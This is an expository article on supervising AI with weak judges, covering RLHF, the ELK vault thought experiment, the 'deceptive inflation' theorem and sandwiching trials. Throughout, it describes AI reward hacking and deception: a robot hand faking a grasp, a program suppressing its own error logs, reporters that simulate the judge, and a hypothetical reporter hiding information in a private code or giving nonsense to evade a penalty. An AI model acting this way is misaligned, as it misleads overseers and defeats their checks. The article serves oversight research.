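# Training AI on novice judgements: does the system learn the task or learn to satisfy the judge?

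## Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check

Developers often train AI systems on human approval. People rate a system's output, and training adjusts the system to earn better ratings. This method suits tasks for which nobody can write down a scoring rule, and it works well when the raters can tell good work from bad, but often they can't do so reliably. A *novice* is a judge who understands what the developers want but lacks the skill, knowledge or time to check whether the system has delivered it. A system trained on novices' judgements may learn the task they had in mind, or it may learn to produce whatever they approve of. Their ratings are a poor guide to which it has learned.

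In an early case from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short videos. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping, as OpenAI reported in *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot was trained on people's judgements of the video, in which a hovering hand and a closed one looked alike. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. DeepMind (2020) later used the case to illustrate how human feedback can itself introduce errors into a system meant to learn what its designer wants.

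### How training on ratings works

The method used to train the robot hand is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. A programmer normally writes the rule that sets the reward, but in RLHF the rule comes from people's judgements.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes three processes that run at the same time. A program acts, at first more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. A separate neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning trains the program to maximise the reward this model predicts, which produces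 new behaviour and new clips to compare. When the program is a chatbot, the person compares written answers instead of clips.

The reward model saves labour. A program may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could watch, but the reward model can score all of it. OpenAI's simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one evaluator less than an hour while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The evaluators did not need to be specialists, and DeepMind (2017) reported that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough.

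The arithmetic makes plain what the reward model learns. It assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and these numbers add up to a total, R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person prefers the first clip with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the totals are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that the person picks the first clip. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for grasping, so R is whatever quantity best accounts for what the person chose.

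Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This assumption accounts for slips of attention, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but not for *systematic errors*, which are mistakes one could predict from the input. Evaluators who mistake a hand hovering in front of an object for a grip will do so in clip after clip, and a reward model that fits their choices well will give the hovering hand a high reward.

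### Quality, rating and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three useful quantities. *True quality* is what the developers want, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it typically takes experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The *human rating* is one person's verdict, usually made in a hurry. The *training score* is a cheap automatic substitute for the human rating, usually the output of a reward model. The hovering hand held nothing, so it had no true quality, but its rating and score were good.

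A system is *reward hacking* when it raises its training score without doing the intended task any better. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe it as an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent. Their running example is a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision. Wen and colleagues list real cases of a boat-game program that circled endlessly to hit the same target and a summariser that raised its score on an automatic measure by producing barely readable text.

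Some reward hacks exploit a gap between the training score and the human rating. Christiano and colleagues found one when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training and did not update the reward model afterwards. A program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that anyone watching would have noticed. Christiano and colleagues concluded that they needed to keep collecting comparisons as the behaviour changed.

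The grasping robot exploited the gap between the human rating and true quality. More comparisons from the same people, looking through the same camera, would have made the reward model better at predicting their ratings but no better at identifying a successful grasp. Wen and colleagues consider this the more harmful failure, because people can't reject bad output that they don't recognise as bad.

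### Two things a model can learn

If ratings rise during training, the model may have learned the *intended task*, which is what the developers want done, as measured by experts or known correct answers. Or it may be a *judge-predicting model*, which has learned to output what the judge would approve, whether or not it is correct.

These two models behave identically wherever the judge is right, because the output the judge approves is also the correct one. Suppose a novice answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and makes a predictable mistake on the other ten. A model that has learned the task gives 100 correct answers but wins the novice's approval for only 90, while a model that predicts the judge gives 90 correct answers and wins approval for all 100. The models' ratings differ only on the ten questions the novice gets wrong, where they favour the model that predicts the judge.

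Training on a novice's ratings does not necessarily produce a model that predicts the judge. A program may learn the truth more easily than the quirks of a particular judge, especially if it already has a good deal of information about the subject. And if the ten mistakes were random, they would contain no pattern to learn. Experiments are needed to determine which outcome training produces in practice.

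### What makes a judge weak

The people who rated the grasping robot saw only a single flat image, which does not show depth. The standard scoring rules for the simulated robots in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque, as an appendix to the paper's longer version explains. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of what can go wrong with the method, reports that fitting a reward model to ratings becomes problematic when the quality of an output depends on something the rater never sees.

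Other judges lack time. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments read a description of one or two sentences and then took three to five seconds over the average comparison. That was enough for most of the Atari games, but on Qbert the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. When the researchers generated the comparisons automatically from the game's real score, the same method eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. They suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. The human result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive. It fits Wen and colleagues' broader claim that raters under strain fall back on shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

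Lack of knowledge is the hardest of these weaknesses to repair. Another camera angle supplies missing information and a longer deadline supplies time, but a layperson given an extra hour still lacks an oncologist's knowledge. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI judges, puts expert labelling in oncology at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours each. Christiano and colleagues could get 5,000 comparisons from about five hours of work, which they priced at $36 based on the US minimum wage. At $500 an hour and one hour per judgement, 5,000 judgements from oncologists would cost $2.5 million.

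Spending more money helps only up to a point, because people can give poor feedback on difficult examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. The 2023 survey counts this as a fundamental problem. The white lines in the grasping scene worked because the researchers had recognised the trick and knew what the evaluators were missing. If nobody on the team can recognise a fault, the team won't know what to add to help evaluators see it.

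### Scalable oversight

Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*. Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 for the fairly modest problem of ensuring safe behaviour when the true objective is impractical to evaluate often. In their example, a cleaning robot should ideally aim for an office that the user would be happy with after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. No user will do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can do well on those signals by sweeping the mess under a rug.

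Their main proposal was to combine many easily obtained signals with a few thorough inspections, so that the robot learns when those signals are reliable. The robot would then no longer be rewarded for hiding the mess, because the user's first reaction to a hidden mess doesn't predict the result of a thorough inspection. The proposal assumes that a thorough inspection gets the right answer, which seems safe enough for an untidy office.

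Later authors dropped the assumption. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, argues that oversight has to scale because frequent human evaluation is expensive and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. It extends the aim to systems that surpass human expertise. Scalable oversight now usually means supervision that keeps working when the system is more capable than its supervisor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that thorough oversight of very powerful models will be too expensive to apply to every action, even where it is possible, and describes handing most of the work to cheaper AI judges. These judges will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee, which puts them in much the same position as a human novice.

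*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalises the problem. A function f encodes what people really want, and f is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. According to the paper, the literature has concentrated on how a person could certify the AI's answers and has neglected how to ensure that the model learns the correct f. This criticism is a little severe, given how many experiments have tried to measure what models learn from weak supervision, but it seems fair as a description of the theoretical work. The neglected question is whether the model learns the intended task or learns to get the judge's approval.

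### Tasks with and without an automatic check

Not every superhuman achievement raises this problem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. Hardly anyone can follow the proof, which Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes as about 60,000 pages long and almost unreadable. Human ratings of how persuasive it was would have been worth very little, but its acceptance did not depend on them.

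It did not depend on them, because Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, contrasts this with asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code is 17 million lines long, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in under four, both on large computers.

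A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to make sure it is the right statement. Here the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A specialist can read a two-line definition and the definitions it rests on, but not 60,000 pages. If a model were trained on such a checker's verdicts, its training score would nearly match the true quality of its work, with no human rater for it to sway.

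Tasks such as giving medical advice and planning research have no such checker, so approval is often the only training signal available. In medicine, patients differ, outcomes arrive late, and a wrong recommendation can read as smoothly as a right one. Expert raters help only so far as they agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with mental health, argues that certified experts can reach different verdicts because they hold different but coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging their ratings will not resolve the difference. It is then unclear what the correct label would be. The worth of a research plan shows only after months of work, and a good plan can fail through bad luck, so a model that writes plans has to learn from what reviewers think of them in advance.

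Models are now more capable than many of the people who judge their work. Almost no one a company could hire would be able to grade the mathematics of a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and graders also struggle with more ordinary material. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used two in-house annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, to check an automated evaluation of revised model answers. They had to mark some examples as "unfamiliar", and they could not guarantee that the revisions had made nothing worse.

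The tasks that matter most have no answer key, so experimenters cannot tell whether a model has learned the task or learned to satisfy its judge. They usually address this with *sandwiching*, which means choosing tasks that are too hard for the novices who supervise the model but not for experts, whose answers stay hidden until the final scoring.

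## The vault thought experiment: why the training labels cannot settle the question

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published the best-known argument that a novice's labels cannot show which kind of model training has produced. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an imaginary vault whose owner has to judge an AI's work through a camera. They ask how developers could train a model to report what it already knows when nobody can check the report. This problem is usually called ELK.

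### The vault and its predictor

The vault holds a diamond. Its owner cannot work the vault's many moving parts well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a *predictor*, a network that takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People watch predicted videos and say which outcomes look good. A second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video people would judge to be good. The judges only need to see whether the diamond is still on its pedestal at the end, so they don't have to understand the actions.

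The search may also turn up actions that swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show an old picture. The predicted video is then accurate and reassuring even though the diamond is gone. This resembles the robot hand that hovered in front of its object, but here the system contains the missing information. To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say, roughly, that a model "knows" a fact when some feature of its computation tracks that fact and the model predicts better as a result.

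The owner could install more cameras. The three authors think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, since the owner would be adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI. They would rather ask the predictor, so they attach a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep answering truthfully when the cases become too complicated for people to judge.

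### The direct translator and the human simulator

To see whether it would, Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, used to calculate how probable each value is given what has been observed. The two nets need not contain the same variables. The predictor might have a variable for whatever occupies each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

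A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the diamond among the points in space and reports where it is. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. If a thief has left a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

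In the training cases people can tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers. They therefore have the same *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, and adding more cases of this sort would not distinguish between them. It is not obvious which reporter training would produce, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu do not claim to know.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the uncertainty itself as a failure, because it seeks a method that works in the worst case. One person proposes a way of training the reporter, and another tries to describe a plausible world in which it fails. One convincing counterexample is enough to reject the proposal. The paper adopts this strict rule out of concern that methods suited to human-level systems might fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to invent new ones. But a counterexample shows only that a failure is possible,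 not how often training on a novice's labels produces a human simulator.

### Better labels

An obvious remedy, which only partly works, is to take labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels the footage. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits flaw 9. A colleague who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the colleague gets the case wrong. A reporter that checks all hundred flaws gets it right, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

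AI assistants might teach people the physics. Christiano, Cotra and Xu grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be competent and honest, but they want a remedy that adds only a little to the computing needed to train the predictor. Teaching people everything the predictor knows could take much more computing than the training itself, because gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less computing than any process that explains things to people.

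A more speculative proposal is to skip the teaching and search for the change to the human's Bayes net that would best predict the video. The best net for prediction might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video very well but be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If the labels cannot separate the reporters, developers may still be able to do so using the reporters' inner workings. They can add a penalty to the loss for some property that a human simulator has and a direct translator lacks.

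Complexity may not reliably distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary, but that dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor works in terms of atoms or fields, the entry for "a person in the room" may be longer than a model of the person asking the question.

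Christiano, Cotra and Xu thought penalising computing time was more promising, because a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas a human simulator has to draw its own from the video. The penalty fails if the reasoning in the training cases is fairly easy, and they left open whether choosing the cases cleverly could prevent this.

Developers could also penalise reporters that use results the predictor computes late, because a human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to always show a diamond, and who will steal the real one only if the theft is undetectable. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, though its fate is still open. A reporter under pressure to answer early can then output "safe" immediately.

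A human simulator reads only the video, so it also works with almost any predictor. Developers could penalise reporters for this, but a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't.

Finally, people could compare answers across cases. If two robberies are nearly identical but only one leaves a visible clue, a human simulator reports that theft and denies the other, which should look suspicious. But a reporter might instead learn to give false answers that are consistent across all the cases people compare. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call their own argument for this far from conclusive, and it is probably the weakest of their counterexamples.

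### The prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples listed up to that point, but it did not have to solve the problem. The organisers found a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals.

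The most popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because true answers should carry useful information that a simulated opinion lacks. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could send the information in a private code, using its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

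Sam Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should change little when the world changes little. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A direct translator would give much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, because inserting a "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes its meaning.

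Several entrants suggested training reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough for direct translation to be the easiest solution, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine-learning researchers similarly believe that a system trained to be honest early will tend to stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that begins to represent the world in an entirely new way. Extending direct translation to the new part might then take more work than simulating a human for that part.

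None of this proves that the problem is insoluble. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### Many bad reporters

The name "human simulator" suggests a machine that models its judge and gives answers the judge will approve. One objection is that this describes only one of a large class of reporters. A reporter can also ignore most of what the predictor has worked out and do its own reasoning, with or without human concepts, and it need not represent a judge at all. If people train such a reporter on questions they can answer, it learns enough to answer those, but it fails on harder ones because it doesn't use the knowledge in the predictor that they require.

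The objection seems right, and the counterexamples support it. The reporter that checks all hundred software flaws does not imitate any actual observer. The prize organisers also extended the term to cover a model that imitates people with AI assistants, who had in turn trained better assistants, and so on. They considered a proposal to train on a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that the model would extrapolate to the truth. But the model might instead imitate a judge only somewhat more careful than any in the data.

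A model that predicts the judge repeats the judge's mistakes, while a reporter that reasons for itself makes its own. An experimenter cannot tell these mistakes apart using yes-or-no questions, because each question has only one wrong answer. With four options, the experimenter can check whether the model picks the same wrong answer as the judge.

### A thousand questions

For most of their report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume the human labels contain no mistakes. In an appendix they concede that their approach in some sense needs labels with zero systematic error, because a human simulator can copy any such error and achieve a lower loss than an honest reporter. They suggest penalising an answer only when a clearly better one exists, having an AI critic point out how the labeller might be wrong, and re-examining the few labels that most influence the result. Some of their examples involve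 error rates of one in a billion, far lower than the rate at which novices make mistakes.

Suppose a novice labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. Of the 200 errors, 150 are predictable mistakes and 50 are random slips. A truthful model answers every question correctly, while a judge-predicting model gives the answer the novice would normally give to that kind of question.

| Questions | Novice's label | Truthful model | Judge-predicting model |
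|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Right | Right, matches the label | Right, matches the label |
| 150 | Predictably wrong | Right, differs from the label | Wrong, matches the label |
| 50 | Wrong by chance | Right, differs from the label | Right, differs from the label |
| Labels matched | | 800 | 950 |
| Correct answers | | 1,000 | 850 |

No model can predict a random slip, so on those 50 questions the best guess at the novice's label is also the correct answer. The judge-predicting model therefore scores 85% to the novice's 80% by avoiding the slips, without having learned anything the novice did not know.

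Researchers often report such gains as *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and a ceiling that the trained model covers. The ceiling is normally the accuracy of a similar model trained on correct answers. If it is 100% here, the judge-predicting model scores

PGR = (85 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.25.

A developer could easily mistake this for partial success at the task. The same figure could come from a model that gets 90% of the novice's 800 correct questions right and 65% of the 200 the novice got wrong. That model would have 720 + 130 = 850 correct answers and a PGR of 0.25. It would make some new mistakes, but it would have learned a good deal that the novice did not know.

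Accuracy on the 200 questions the judge gets wrong distinguishes these models. The truthful model scores 100%, the mixed one 65% and the judge-predicting one 25%. If the experimenter can exclude the random slips, the judge-predicting model's score falls to zero. Calculating these scores requires knowing which labels are wrong, so somebody has to supply the correct answers.

Random errors do little harm by comparison. If all 200 mistakes had been slips, the judge-predicting model would also have answered all 1,000 questions correctly. This assumes that right answers outnumber slips on every kind of question and that the model learns the pattern instead of memorising individual labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes image classifiers that did memorise, fitting 99–100% of the wrong labels in their training data. Its method for finding these labels inside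 the trained network worked well overall, but most of the labels it missed were easy to confuse. People's predictable mistakes may therefore also be the hardest to clean up automatically.

### A judge who sees only part of the situation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned a worry much like the vault's into a theorem about RLHF. A program goes through a sequence of states, s, which might be everything that happens on a computer. Its true value to the judge is G(s). The judge sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms beliefs B about which sequences could have produced it. The apparent value of s is the average over those possibilities:

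G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every possible s′.

The theorem assumes a single judge with fixed values, who chooses between two observations using the exponential rule from ordinary RLHF, applied to apparent value. The same state always produces the same observation. The developers collect unlimited comparisons, wrongly assume the judge saw everything, and find the *policy*, or way of behaving, that scores best. Most of these assumptions favour RLHF, since the judge wants the right things and is handicapped only by a restricted view.

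Under these conditions, RLHF learns the apparent value and trains the program to maximise it. Lang and colleagues compare the resulting policy with the truly best one. They prove that when no policy is both truly best and best-looking, the trained policy must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the judge overestimates the trained policy by more than the best one, and the trained policy looks better. In *overjustification*, the judge underestimates the trained policy by less than the best one, but the trained policy is actually worse because it gives up real value to look good.

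For any policy, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The best-looking policy has a higher average apparent value and a lower average true value than the truly best policy, so the difference between the two values is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation on average, less underestimation, or both.

The main example from Lang and colleagues is a program that installs software and can suppress its own error messages. Suppose a logged failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. When the log is empty, the judge cannot tell a hidden failure from no attempt. A judge who thinks the two equally likely values an empty log at −3, so hiding a failure looks better than logging it, although it is worse. The judge would have to put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%, to rate hiding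 below logging. If half of all attempts fail, the judge overestimates the program by 1.5 points on average. Lang and colleagues found this same overestimate when they ran ordinary RLHF with a simulated judge.

A suspicious judge causes the opposite problem. If attempts succeed only 10% of the time, it is best not to try. But a judge who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values that log at −5.4, lower than the −5 for a failure logged honestly. In the simulation, RLHF produced a program that made the attempt anyway and logged everything.

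Lang and colleagues then supposed that the developers know the judge's beliefs exactly and allow for them in training. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour in four test cases, while the corrected version found it in three, though they consider one of those successes luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the program suppressed errors. The judge's comparisons therefore cannot show how much the judge minds the suppression, and many different sets of values fit those choices perfectly. Even with unlimited labels and a perfect model of the judge, developers could not tell which set is correct in this case.

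The theorem describes ideal policies after unlimited data, so we cannot use it to predict how far a real training run will go. It also covers only judges who lack information. Many novices see everything but misunderstand it, which seems to be a closely related problem. When answers are either right or wrong and the judge is certain of each verdict, overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but approved, which experimenters can measure directly.

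### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a working counterpart to the vault. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when it was "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and in geography Bob takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital. Training eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of questions gave 96 "quirky" models.

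The reporter was a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity and scores statements for truth. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in Alice's contexts only, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. Alice's answers are correct, so a probe that fits them could be tracking either the truth or what the model is about to say. Testing in Bob's contexts distinguishes these possibilities, because there the model's answer can differ from the truth.

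The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's own answers got 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts got 0.87. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores, so the probes mostly behaved like direct translators. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%.

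Language models process text in successive layers, and the result depended on which layer was probed. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, even though the training labels were the same. This is perhaps the clearest experimental illustration of the vault argument, because the labels did not determine which kind of reporter emerged.

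Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that needs almost no labels and looks for a pattern that is consistent between a statement and its negation. It did worse with more data, recovering 54% of the gap when they fitted it to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when they fitted it to all the data. A separate detector, which they set up using only Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, so it could often warn that an answer was untrustworthy even though it could not supply the right one.

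These numbers are encouraging, but the experiment's design gave the probes an advantage. The models were trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, so representing the truth remained useful throughout training. A model trained entirely on a novice's labels would have no contexts where the labels were reliably correct. The experiment shows that a network can represent the truth internally while giving wrong answers, but leaves open whether it would do so if representing the truth had never improved its performance in training.

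### Probes since 2025

Later work has confirmed that models often contain information that they don't state in their outputs. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. A single word is easy to recognise once found, but the vault's owner has no similar way to check an answer.

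Finding a correct answer with a probe does not prove that the model knew it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes could often recover the right result of a calculation when the model gave a wrong one. But the probes could also recover the numbers in the question, so they may have learned to do some of the arithmetic themselves, like the reporter that reasons for itself but on a smaller scale.

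Transfer to new material has been a more serious problem. A probe in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) detected faulty reasoning with an AUROC of about 0.95. It caught one case where the model used 30 for the number of days in a week and rated its own confidence five out of five. When the researchers applied a probe trained on mathematics problems to a different benchmark, its AUROC fell to 0.54–0.55, barely better than guessing. The medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) worked well across changes of linguistic register but failed on negated statements and on questions from another exam collection. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an older suspicion that would explain such failures, which is that a probe may have found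 a feature that merely correlates with truth in its training data.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on a 70-billion-parameter model transferred well among five kinds of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, the false answers a model gives to agree with its user. Transfer between sycophancy and the other kinds was substantially better in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. That training seems to make the network represent sycophancy separately from other falsehoods. Wen and colleagues likewise found that a probe failed on a model trained with RLHF. Probes therefore seem least dependable on models that have learned to satisfy a judge, so an experimenter who wants to identify such a model still needs correct answers to the questions the judge got wrong.

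## Sandwiching: the proposal and its first trial

Sandwiching gets those correct answers from experts but does not use their answers in training. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the vault argument, proposed the method in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. Cotra wanted researchers to practise supervising superhuman systems by working with existing models. For this, a model needs to surpass only the people who supervise it.

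### Medical advice from GPT-3

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. It had absorbed a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text, so it might answer a medical question the way a random internet user would. The question was whether people with no medical training could get it to give the best advice it was capable of, and how they would know if they had succeeded.

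GPT-3 knew more about medicine than most people but less than doctors. In sandwiching, named for the model's position between these two groups, the less knowledgeable group supervises the model and the doctors grade the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned this idea into a detailed experimental procedure and reported its first trial.

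In Bowman and colleagues' version, the model has most of the skill and knowledge the task requires but doesn't reliably use it. They call a model *capable* of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on good examples, would make it perform well, and *misaligned* if it is capable but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. The experts, who can judge the work properly, take part only at the end.

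Until then, the novices may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. In the medical example, they can't consult a doctor or a medical journal. This is because the supervisors of a truly superhuman system would have no better-informed person to ask. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on Cotra's proposal that this requirement made the problem interesting but that many readers would miss it. Cotra agreed that the proposal should have emphasized it more.

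The procedure has two loops. In the inner loop, the novices try to align the model, revising their approach until they are convinced it works. The experts then examine the model and compare it with one trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method of supervision and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether methods of that kind work, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do. The aim is a method that novices can apply correctly at the first attempt, because with a superhuman system there would be no outer loop in which to correct their mistakes.

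Cotra suggested several other sandwiching experiments. People who can't code could try to train a model to write short functions as well as one trained by professional programmers. People who speak only English or only French could try to train a translation model as good as one trained by bilinguals. The novices might use other models to explain technical terms, split a hard question among many people, or ask the model to justify its answers in simpler language. All of these methods are allowed as long as the experts' knowledge doesn't leak into the tools.

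### Choosing a task

Cotra wanted tasks with no automatic check, which ruled out board games such as Go. She thought researchers should start from an existing large model without making it bigger. She also wanted the result to be of some practical use, mainly as a sign that the task was hard enough. OpenAI had already come close to this proposal with a model trained on people's ratings to summarise Reddit posts. It wrote better summaries than the posters had, but the raters were still able to judge them.

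Another researcher later reduced the requirements to four: a trustworthy measure of success, a model able to outperform the novices, room for improvement over ordinary training on their labels, and a plausible plan for achieving that improvement. The third is the hardest to meet, because ordinary training has to fall short because of the labels rather than the model. If the model is too weak for the task, better supervision won't help much. Ideally, a larger model trained on the same labels would do no better, which would suggest that the labels were the problem.

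The same researcher considered a task in which a model answers questions about a long document, while each novice sees only a snippet of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The task scored five out of five for its measure of success, because people who read the whole document could check the answers. It scored only two for room for improvement, because a model already trained on short documents might do nearly as well without clever supervision, and a larger model would probably do better still.

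### The first trial

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to show that suitable tasks existed and that novices could get useful help from a model they couldn't trust. Their assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot trained with RLHF to be helpful. They did not update the model during the trial, and participants could only talk to it.

The researchers used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests understanding of stories and articles of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants lacked the knowledge for MMLU, and the limit of five minutes per question left them too little time to read the QuALITY texts in full.

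Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any practice effect would have made the assistant look less useful. They also stated their confidence in every answer. The instructions warned that the assistant alone would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right.

| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | Timed QuALITY, % correct |
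|---|---|---|
| Average participant alone | 57 | 49 |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66 | 50 |
| Model, asked directly | 57 | 59 |
| Model, best setting | 66 | 67 |
| Average participant with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90 | 94 |

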